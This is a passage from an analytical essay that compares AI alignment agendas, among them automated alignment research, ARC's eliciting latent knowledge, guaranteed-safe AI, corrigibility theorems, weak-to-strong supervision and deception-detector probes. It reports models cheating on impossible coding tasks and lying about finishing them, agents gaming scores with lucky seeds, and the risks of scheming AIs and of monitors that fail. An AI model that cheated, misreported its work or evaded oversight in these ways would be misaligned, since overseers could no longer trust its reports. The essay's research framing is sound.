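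The toy model leaves out time. Keeping each generation in the basin takes work beyond making it more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny say this extra work could be negligible or take ten times as much effort as capabilities work. At ten times, a step that takes a careless rival one month would take a careful project with the same resources 11 months. The AIs might gain time by reaching agreements with rivals or sharing methods that make rivals' systems safer.

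Greenblatt and Stastny would hand work over only to AIs slightly more capable than the job requires. They think weaker AIs are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. Such AIs would already work much faster than people, so they could study at length whether to build something smarter.

### Would anyone notice the mistakes?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that handing alignment work over to AIs could end in catastrophe even if no AI is scheming. They imagine each generation of AIs working with people to estimate the chance that the next one is scheming. They worry that the estimate could look convincing but be badly wrong, leading people to release a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe.

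This can happen when many pieces of research share a flaw. Suppose that, before anyone studies it, the next generation of AI has an even chance of scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they lower the chance to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong and the results aren't evidence either way. The chance of scheming is then about 5 per cent, roughly fifty times higher, even if every paper reports its results correctly.

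Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more assumptions than human researchers do, because the AIs may be copies of one model or have learned from the same data. They also expect the AIs' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Other mistakes may be unlike any a person would make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals its purpose to the model under test. AIs could also produce so much research that reviewers would have to hurry.

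Current models already do misleading work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45 per cent of the time, and that GPT-5.5 lied about completing such a task in 29 per cent of samples. The researchers concede that many such errors are currently fairly easy to catch. The figures are therefore better evidence that AIs doing research will make misleading claims than that reviewers will believe them.

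Leike suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times. That would catch random errors, but not blind spots the copies share. A reader commenting on *Alignment is not solved* adds that research involves small judgements throughout, down to what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody could pick them out and check them all. In the toy model, mistakes like these would act like the 0.02 that each generation loses, so the first systems would have to be better to succeed.

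### Which research can people check?

Carlsmith is more hopeful, because he thinks people can check some kinds of alignment research much better than others. Research is easiest to check when people can measure success with a number, such as how often a model cheats. Experimental science is harder to judge, but people have a good record at it because they can test a theory's predictions. Conceptual research is the hardest because, as in philosophy, people can do little except think about whether an argument is right, and they often disagree.

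He would therefore have AIs begin with experiments and use the results to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that they can still mark. This would give them some idea of how it would do on problems too hard to mark.

Bowkis and colleagues object that such evidence is only as good as people's understanding of how training generalises, which people can't test directly on work they can't assess. Breaking a hard question into easier parts helps only to a point, because somebody still has to combine the answers and allow for errors the answers share.

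An alignment mistake might come to light only after a dangerous system has been released. In other fields, scientists usually correct their mistakes eventually. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether, and they gave the idea up after experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin of UK AISI suggests that alignment may lack tasks in which researchers can safely learn by trial and error.

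Research that makes AI more capable has plenty of such tasks. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that people can judge that research by results such as revenue, and can try again when it fails. The commenter thinks it may therefore be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Carlsmith partly agrees, because mistakes in alignment research could do far more harm. If the commenter is right, handing research to AIs could widen the gap between what AI can do and what people can make safe.

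Researchers can test some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AIs problems that people solved after the AIs' training cutoff, or asking non-experts to judge AI work in a field where experts know the right answers. If non-experts with AI help could reliably tell sound research from plausible mistakes, Carlsmith's plan would look much more promising.

### What if there is no time to wait?

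A developer may hand work over to AIs that she knows are not ready, because waiting seems even more dangerous. Suppose that handing over today has a 60 per cent chance of going well, and that another month of preparation would raise this to 65 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a reckless rival causes a catastrophe during that month, waiting gives only a 58.5 per cent chance of a good outcome, so she should hand over today despite the 40 per cent chance of disaster. If the chance of the rival causing a catastrophe were 2 per cent, waiting would give a 63.7 per cent chance of a good outcome, and she should wait.

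Handing work over to an AI can therefore become the best choice at a level of alignment far below the level at which it is safe. Greenblatt and Stastny warn that handing over might become extremely risky as time runs out. Carlsmith stresses that people need to make time by holding back the development of more capable AI, even if AIs can do the alignment research.

Alongside its 2026 scenario, *AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project published an alignment roadmap for a responsible company with a lead of months rather than years. The roadmap accepts substantial risk and calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. This doesn't contradict the estimate of over 90 per cent from Greenblatt, who helped write the roadmap, because his estimate applies only once the AIs have made a good start, and the roadmap covers the more doubtful task of getting to that point.

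The scenario recommends a much longer slowdown, so that people can work for years with AIs of roughly human ability. One of its authors agrees that, even then, making AIs good enough at philosophy to be worth deferring to may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

Companies could also hand work over to AIs too late. Greenblatt and Stastny worry that because handing over sounds frightening, companies will put it off while they keep making their AIs more capable. By the time people had to rely on those AIs, the AIs would be harder to oversee and more likely to be scheming.

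People might be able to recover from handing work over to AIs too soon. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs may well give decisions back to people, who should therefore keep their own institutions intact. That would help if the AIs meant well but were unwise and recognised that they were. AIs that wanted power would be the least willing to return it, so the chance of a reversal is a reason to accept less wisdom in the first systems, but hardly a reason to accept less alignment.

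## Which conception fits theoretical and formal agendas?

The binary conception seems to fit a single proof, because a proof with a gap in it proves nothing. But most formal agendas need researchers to reject many wrong ideas, settle on a precise question, prove an answer and connect it to real AI systems, and some of those steps have value before the last one is finished.

### How can one counterexample defeat a proposal?

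The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has looked for training methods that would work however AI turns out to think. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains ARC's approach with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI operates the vault's defences. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Those actions might stop a thief, but they might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the trick somewhere in its internal activity, but people see only the video. ARC wanted to train a "reporter" that reads this activity and answers honestly when people ask whether the diamond is still there.

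The obvious method, training the reporter on cases that people fully understand, may not keep it honest in harder ones. A dishonest reporter could also answer every training question correctly by reporting what a person watching the video would believe, rather than translating what the predictor represents into human terms. Its answers would differ from an honest reporter's only when the video would fool a person, and the training contains no such cases.

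ARC treats research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a case where it fails. For example, after the first method fails, the builder might suggest that AI assistants teach people enough science to see through tricks that would otherwise fool them. The breaker answers that training a predictor might be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than science, so people would still fall behind. If this case is plausible, the builder needs a new proposal, even if nobody has shown that the case is likely.

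Christiano and colleagues set this strict test because they fear that a method that works for human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, leaving no time to find another. The test is also quick, since people can often think of a failure in minutes, while an experiment would take months to reveal it.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC found counterexamples to all the main families of ideas, but gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had previously listed. One winning idea was to penalise a reporter for changing its answers abruptly. For example, a thief might put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up between two frames, a reporter that imitates human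 beliefs switches from "stolen" to "safe", while an honest one keeps answering "stolen". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding "not" changes such a description only slightly but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

ARC was paying for partial progress on a problem with a binary test. This makes sense if failed proposals help people find a good one. Suppose there are eight promising ideas, exactly one of which works, and a team has time to develop two. Its chance of success is 25 per cent. If someone finds a counterexample that rules out four of the seven ideas that don't work, the team's chance rises to 50 per cent, even though the problem is still unsolved.

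In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible story of failure at 25 to 50 per cent. If the search failed, he hoped to learn why by finding a simple situation in which misalignment seems inevitable. He called this a second kind of "victory condition". Even if the search succeeded, he didn't expect a proof of safety. Developers would still have to build and test the method to establish whether real systems were reliable, and he thought this could take far more work than the theory.

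### How does ARC measure progress now?

ARC had trouble telling how close it was to a solution. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes the problem of the reporter as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing models. In 2025 ARC reorganised its work around the more measurable goal of analysing a network's structure to estimate how often it will do something, using less computing power than running it on many random inputs would take.

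The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a 1-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate the chance of catastrophe. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the chance of each condition separately, using about 3 million trials in total, and multiply the results. As with combined safeguards, the estimate is only as reliable as the evidence that the conditions are independent.

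ARC conjectures that knowing a network's structure always allows people to do at least as well as random testing. If they run a network on N random inputs and average the results, the expected squared error is

variance of the output / N

The conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that every network has a fairly short explanation that an algorithm could use to achieve an error at least this small in about the same computing time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", which roughly means it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour it has seen. This rule could help against a model that behaves well only while people are watching. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the conjecture isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

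The goal does allow a graded score, which is how much computing power a method saves. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates the averages, variances and more complex statistics of each layer's activity from those of the layer before. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew when it estimated the probability of rarer events.

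Those networks were untrained, so they had learned nothing that could be dangerous. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he came back to lead the organisation in 2026, Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining a set of tiny ones called AlgZoo would be "a huge milestone".

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists three things a method for aligning powerful AI would need besides good estimates: a way to identify structure as training creates it, a way to deal with real-world data, and a mathematical definition of the behaviour people want. ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of the first, and has spent little time on the other two.

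Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He defines success as achieving all three of these goals: finding explanations of trained models automatically, extending the methods to real-world data, and answering questions that random testing can't. If the three were independent and equally likely, each would have about a 46 per cent chance. Making one of them certain would raise the chance of overall success to about 21 per cent, so that achievement would be valuable progress even though it might do little good alone.

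Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 to 19.6 per cent. This includes smaller benefits that don't require full success. If the whole 0.4-point reduction came from the 10 per cent chance of full success, full success would have to cut the risk by 4 points. He doesn't say how much of the reduction comes from full success, so a funder can't use the estimate to work out the value of ARC's work on the binary conception.

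He also thinks that if the bet fails, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. Such an early warning makes an all-or-nothing agenda much cheaper to try. If a project had a 10 per cent chance of success and would take five years to succeed, but any failure would be clear after one year, a funder who stopped as soon as failure was clear would pay for 1.4 years on average. When the difficulty is completely unknown, a funder usually has no such warning.

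### What would a safety proof guarantee?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a research agenda for using powerful AI systems without trusting them. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which outcomes are acceptable, for example that a plan for running a power grid must not raise the chance of a blackout by more than 1 in 10,000 compared with doing nothing. A verifier checks a proof that the plan meets the specification in the world model. An untrusted AI can search for the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

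The verifier either accepts a proof or rejects it, but what an accepted proof provides is a limit on risk, and only if the model is right. If ε is the proved limit and δ is the chance that the model or specification is wrong in a way that matters, then

real risk ≤ ε + δ

If ε is 1 in a million and δ is 1 in 100, the real risk could be as high as about 1 per cent. Lowering ε to 1 in a billion would barely change that limit, while halving δ would roughly halve it. The threshold conception suits this agenda because the guarantee becomes useful once ε + δ falls below the risk people accept for the job. A failed attempt to prove a limit of 1 in a million may still produce a proof of 1 in 1,000, which could be enough for a less dangerous job.

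The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work through its Safeguarded AI programme. In a revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, programme director Nora Ammann expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. She wants tools that help people audit both by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases. The programme also includes monitors that check whether the world behaves as the model predicts, which could warn people that δ is larger than they thought.

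ARIA originally hoped to build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper", by showing that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains that AI then advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement became less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning branch and now focuses first on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update, the decision to move the branch's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof was made in late 2025.

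The change also makes the programme's value more graded. A gatekeeper for powerful AI does little until the proofs work and developers agree to use them, but a verified piece of software can protect its users even if nobody verifies the next one. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, such as the core of an operating system, withstood determined attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. She counts demonstrations like this as success in the narrow sense, and hopes other people will build more important applications after the programme ends in 2027. However, the new target is further from the original one, because a hundred verified programs might make it harder for a hostile AI to break into computers but wouldn't show that any AI is aligned.

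David Dalrymple, who designed the programme and led it before Ammann, also became less worried. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of extinction risk from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. According to Transformer, he was hopeful at the time that aligned but weaker models could help people supervise stronger ones. ARIA doesn't give his estimate as a reason for changing the programme, but such an estimate affects the value of any alignment agenda. At the midpoint of each range, an agenda that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by 4.5 percentage points under his old estimate and by about 0.65 under his new one. A funder who holds the threshold conception has less reason to relax, because even a 5 per cent risk of extinction is far above any limit that regulators in other industries would accept.

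### What would a theorem about corrigibility secure?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, including what it would mean for an agent to have goals and still accept correction. Soares and colleagues set out this problem, known as corrigibility, in 2015. An agent with the goal of completing a task usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't finish the task once it is off. Soares and colleagues wanted to find goals that would remove this reason without making the agent useless or giving it a reason to get itself switched off.

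A theorem in a paper for the January 2026 AAAI conference offers one solution. In its game, an AI can act, wait for a person's approval or let the person switch it off, and each may know things the other doesn't. The AI has five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to the person, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The theorem shows that the best policy for this AI is to accept correction, however irrational the person is. A further result extends this to many steps and puts an upper limit on the chance of failure when the AI learns or plans imperfectly.

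The strict order matters because a large enough reward can outweigh any fixed penalty. Suppose a plan is worth 1,000 points but has a 1 in a million chance of disabling the off-switch, and a safer plan is worth 10. If the penalty for disabling the switch is 100 million points, the expected penalty is 100, so an agent that adds rewards and penalties together still chooses the dangerous plan. An agent that ranks preserving the switch above all rewards chooses the safer plan, however many points it gives up.

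But a strict order can make an agent useless. If one action seems even slightly more deferential than another, the agent must choose it, and may never consider its task. The proposed solution is to make the safety goals simple tests of the next step, which the agent can pass completely, for example by waiting for approval. Several actions can then tie on safety, and the agent chooses between them based on its task. This requires an agent that looks no further than its next step when it applies those tests, and nobody has shown how to train a powerful AI to do that reliably.

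Even if nobody proved anything further, the theorem would show that corrigibility is a coherent goal, at least in this game, and would give developers a definite target. It wouldn't make any existing system safer, because developers can't yet choose a neural network's goals precisely enough to apply it. Its value for reducing risk is close to binary, because it depends almost entirely on whether someone finds a way to train an agent with this goal.

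Negative results can be useful even if no one finishes the larger theory. Related work proves that the communication needed to align an AI with a list of values grows at least in proportion to the length of the list, even if everyone involved reasons perfectly. Other proofs show that no general procedure can verify that an arbitrary agent will be safe forever, although people can check its behaviour over short periods. Researchers can already use these results to avoid hopeless targets, such as a complete list of human values.

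### What changes if AI can prove the theorems?

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years. In *Archive for August, 2026*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One of them, which Henry Yuen had worked on as a student, concerns how hard it is to win many copies of a quantum game at once. Another result shows that it is hard to compute even rough approximations for the Closest Vector Problem, which involves finding the point on a regular grid nearest to a given target.

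Formal alignment agendas could benefit a great deal from AI that helps find proofs. Suppose an agenda has a 30 per cent chance of stating the right theorem, a 20 per cent chance of then proving it, and a 30 per cent chance of applying it to real systems. Its overall chance of success is 1.8 per cent. If AI raises the chance of finding a proof to 90 per cent, the overall chance becomes 8.1 per cent. Work on stating the right theorem also becomes more valuable. Raising the chance of stating it correctly from 30 to 40 per cent would then add 2.7 percentage points to the overall chance, compared with 0.6 without AI's help.

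Mathematicians had stated these problems precisely before AI solved them, but many alignment problems still lack a precise statement. ARC hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture. Someone has to state a theorem before an AI can prove it, and if the AI writes the statement too, people have to judge whether the statement expresses what they want.

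A computer-checked proof establishes only the statement the computer checked, which may be narrower than what people take it to show. After OpenAI released the checked code for its proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, Peter Woit complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the company's announcement had claimed more than the released material covered. In AI safety, such a gap could lead people to trust a system whose proof doesn't cover the danger they have in mind.

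Christiano gives an example of how hard it is to ask the right question. People might use ARC's tools to estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. The estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model would succeed so well that an investigation would find nothing. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that mathematics can settle such questions at all. Whether an employee did what her manager wanted depends on the purpose of the request, what the manager had misunderstood and how other people were affected, and the commenter doubts that any general definition could capture all this.

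That objection is strongest against attempts to define everything people want. A narrower statement, such as "this program never reveals a password", is much easier to get right. So Carlsmith counts formal methods, along with experiments, among the best ways for people to check alignment research done by AI.

Proofs that take little effort can also help people find better statements. A researcher could propose a definition, have an AI derive its consequences, and discard it the same day if one of them is absurd. ARC's builder-breaker game could go through many more rounds this way. But someone still has to notice what a definition leaves out. When the corrigibility theorem appeared online, one reader asked whether its list of priorities should include not killing all the humans. The reply was that the rule against irreversible effects already covers it.

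## Which conception fits empirical agendas?

The graded conception fits some empirical agendas better than others, though it seems natural for empirical work in general because experiments usually produce something people can use long before researchers finish the agenda. Scalable oversight and deception detection illustrate the difference. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. Researchers in deception detection look for signs in a model's internal activity that it is saying something it believes to be false. Both groups report steady gains in their scores, but gains of the same size don't always improve safety by the same amount.

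### How much can a weak supervisor teach a stronger model?

Nobody can yet practise supervising a superhuman AI, so researchers use a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the superhuman system. They train the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included, and measure how much of its ability it still shows. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

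PGR = (result − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on the correct answers. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 80, and the strong model scores 75 after learning from the weak supervisor. The strong model has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75 per cent. A PGR of zero would mean that the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

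In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The models being trained had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 23 per cent. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97 per cent in five days, for about $18,000.

Not all of the agents' methods worked in other settings. The best one also helped on mathematics and coding problems, while another helped on mathematics but not on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, such as picking lucky random seeds, and the researchers had predicted none of them. Wen and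 colleagues therefore recommend testing such methods on entirely new data.

In a follow-up from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a similar measure for ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. They calculated how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one each method closed. They then combined the results from several benchmarks by a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, so the combined score is graded only for methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60 per cent.

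The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, and their methods also worked on larger models. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The company did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

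All these tasks have answers that a computer can mark. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike isn't sure why his team made so little progress on hard tasks without clear answers. His best guess is that the ones the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques add little. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

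### Does 75 per cent of the gap mean 75 per cent of the safety?

In the example with scores of 60, 75 and 80, the supervisor makes 40 errors per 100 answers, the strong model makes 25, and with perfect supervision it would make 20. The method removes three-quarters of the errors that perfect supervision would remove, but only 37.5 per cent of all errors. If every error does the same small harm, harm also falls by 37.5 per cent.

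PGR can fall while the system improves. If researchers find a better supervisor that scores 70, and the strong model's score rises from 75 to 76, PGR drops from 75 to 60 per cent. A funder who paid for PGR alone would count this improvement as a loss.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose 19 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling are ordinary mistakes, and the other point comes from cases where the supervisor approves something dangerous. A method could recover 15 points of ordinary mistakes, for a PGR of 75 per cent, and leave all the danger in place, while a method that fixed only the dangerous cases would remove all the danger with a PGR of 5 per cent. The first outcome is a concern because a strong model can average out a supervisor's random mistakes but may learn its consistent ones.

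For superhuman systems, nobody could calculate the PGR, because measuring the ceiling requires correct answers. This is why Chen and colleagues list scalable oversight among the tasks that are hard to supervise, even though the small-scale version has a precise score. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger calls the resulting task "one-shotting alignment". Developers would need a training process they trusted in advance, because they couldn't reliably check the model it produced.

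Bowkis and colleagues propose one score that can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. An AI would condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work, and a second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from them. The better the predictions, the more a human reviewer could learn by reading only the short version. But a faithful summary would score equally well whether or not the original research was sound.

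### When is an alarm worth reading?

Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a detector catches 99 per cent of deceptive answers but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are deceptive and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

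where b is the share of answers that are deceptive, known as the base rate, c is the share of deceptive answers the detector catches, and f is the share of honest answers it flags. With b at 0.1 per cent and c at 99 per cent, the result depends on f as follows:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 answers | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,990 | 1% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
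| 0.1% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 99% |

The false-alarm rate falls tenfold with each row, but most of the benefit comes between 1 and 0.01 per cent. This is the logistic success curve again, because each tenfold cut multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by ten. The curve is steepest where false alarms are about as common as deception. If deception were a hundred times rarer, the detector would need a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower to be equally useful.

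*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors designed to predict a model's misconduct before the model acts, sets an explicit threshold. A monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25 per cent of bad cases and at least 70 per cent of its alarms are real, assuming that 8 per cent of cases are bad. To meet this threshold, a monitor that misses exactly 25 per cent would need a false-alarm rate below about 2.8 per cent. If only 1 case in 1,000 were bad, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.03 per cent.

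Serious misconduct may be rarer still. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none raised a highest-severity alert. These are alerts rather than confirmed cases, so they don't establish the true base rate. But if 1 run in 10,000 involved deception, a detector that caught 99 per cent of those runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 99 false alarms in every 100.

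A second check can make a mediocre detector useful. Suppose deception is again 1 in 1,000, the detector has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and a slower monitor reviews each of its alarms. If the monitor confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 90 per cent of the alarms that reach a person are real. The pair still catches 89 per cent of deceptive answers. A threshold on the share of real alarms therefore applies to the whole monitoring system, and a detector that fails it on its own may be good enough as the first stage. This works only if the monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the detector.

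### How good are the detectors?

Most detectors of this kind are probes trained on a model's internal activity during honest and dishonest answers. Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen dishonest example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50 per cent.

The best probes now do slightly better than monitors that read an agent's actions, and they cost far less to run. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations, then tested them on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task. On one set of tasks, their probes reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, against 97.7 for the strongest monitor that read only actions. Performance was still improving when they ran out of training data, but they warn that false alarms may be a problem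 in real use.

A high AUROC can hide poor performance at the low false-alarm rates that rare events require. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims had an AUROC of 97.9 per cent. It caught 57 per cent of cases when researchers allowed false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, but only 19 per cent when they allowed 1 per cent. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the base rate affects the detection of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 87.9 per cent, but only 7.6 per cent of its alarms would be real if attackers hijacked 2 per cent of runs, and 0.4 per cent if they hijacked 0.1 per cent.

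Whether such a detector is good enough depends on what people want from it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes a weak hope and a strong hope. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditing models. This needs only a moderate signal and fits the graded conception. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95 per cent probability that it has no hidden goal. This is a threshold, which Cooney and colleagues considered far out of reach.

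In one study, researchers trained models to lie about hidden beliefs and found that two existing detectors did little or no better than guessing. Their new probe reached a balanced accuracy of 65 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They also found a calibration error in an influential earlier study, which had reported catching at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms. The corrected figure was 73 per cent.

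Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better. They tested eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from the same collection by Cooney and colleagues, and their probes had an AUROC above 90 per cent on five. However, a simpler method did about as well on average, which was to ask the model whether it had been truthful and compare the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. On one model the probe reached only 63 per cent, perhaps because the model did not really believe it had the goal.

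Probes can also learn to detect the wrong thing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes, and each failed at least one test designed to separate truth from something that usually accompanies it. Many were partly detecting whether the model had followed its instructions. A new probe with better-balanced training data passed every test, but the researchers expect other confusions to remain. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector recognised almost all the deception that researchers had told a model to produce, but barely distinguished spontaneous deception from honest answers.

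People worry most about spontaneous, strategic deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of it that they can confidently label. It is often unclear whether a model's false statement is meant to change someone's beliefs, like a poker player's bluff, or misleads without intent, like a stick insect's camouflage. It can also be unclear whether a model in a fictional scenario is only playing a part. If a detector raised no alarms on about 30,000 honest answers, testers would have evidence that its false-alarm rate was below 0.01 per cent, but they have no comparable way to measure how much strategic deception it would catch.

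### Five questions for any agenda

A funder can work out which conception fits an agenda by asking five questions.

1. Is an unfinished result usable? If not, the agenda is binary. A detector that catches half of all lies may be usable, unlike half a proof.
2. Does something search for the remaining flaw? If an attacker or a misaligned model might, the threshold conception fits better.
3. Can failures be corrected? If they can, the graded conception fits better. If a single failure could be final, the threshold conception does.
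4. Do the benefits add to those of other methods? If a method is useful only alongside others, the threshold applies to the combination.
5. Does the measure track real use? If not, a funder can't award credit according to the score, even if the true benefit is graded.

The table lists answers to these questions for these two agendas and those in the earlier sections. The answers are judgements about each agenda's main purpose, and several could each change after one good experiment.

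| Agenda | Usable unfinished? | Flaws sought out? | Failures correctable? | Adds to other methods? | Measure tracks use? | Best fit | What would change this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training current models' behaviour | Yes | By some users | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Graded | Failures that people can't see or undo |
| Scalable oversight of superhuman AI | Yes | If the AI is misaligned | Perhaps not | Partly | Not yet | Threshold | A reliable way to notice and reverse bad approvals |
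| Debate | Yes | By the dishonest debater | Depends on the decision | Yes | Partly | Threshold | Use only for decisions people can reverse (graded) |
| Deception detection | Yes | If the AI is misaligned | If the alarm is early enough | Yes | Poorly | Threshold | Cheap, independent checks on every alarm (graded) |
| Representation engineering | Yes | If the AI is misaligned | In current models | Yes | Partly | Graded | Use as the only safeguard on a very capable model |
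| Fully reverse-engineering a network | Partly | If the AI is misaligned | In current models | Yes | Partly | Binary, as proof that nothing is hidden | Partial accounts that reliably expose hidden goals |
| AI control | Yes | Yes, by assumption | Up to some level of capability | Yes | Partly | Threshold | Use only where any sabotage would be minor (graded) |
| Unlearning | Yes | By people who want the knowledge | Not after serious misuse | Partly | Partly | Threshold | Nobody trying to recover the knowledge (graded) |
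| Quantilizers | Yes | Less, by design | Depends on the job | Yes | Untested | Graded | So many decisions that a rare disaster becomes likely |
| Evaluations and rare-failure estimates | Only if they can change a decision | If the AI recognises tests | Before release | Yes | Partly | Threshold | Developers who widen a model's use step by step (graded) |
| Handing research over to AI | Yes, for work people can check | If the AI is scheming | Early on | Partly | Poorly | Threshold | People able to correct every generation (graded) |
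| Guaranteed-safe AI | Yes, as weaker guarantees | If the AI exploits errors in the world model | Sometimes | Yes | If the world model is right | Threshold | A focus on separate pieces of software (graded) |
| ARC's explanations of networks | Little | Yes, by assumption | Not at the intended level | Needs other parts | Only for simple networks | Close to binary | Useful estimates for real trained models |
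| Corrigibility theorems | Little | By the AI, if its goals reward it | No, if the off-switch fails | Needs a training method | No | Close to binary | A way to train the proposed goals into a network |
| Natural abstractions | Some concepts | Not directly | Before use | Yes | Not yet | Close to binary | Tools that identify a real model's concepts |
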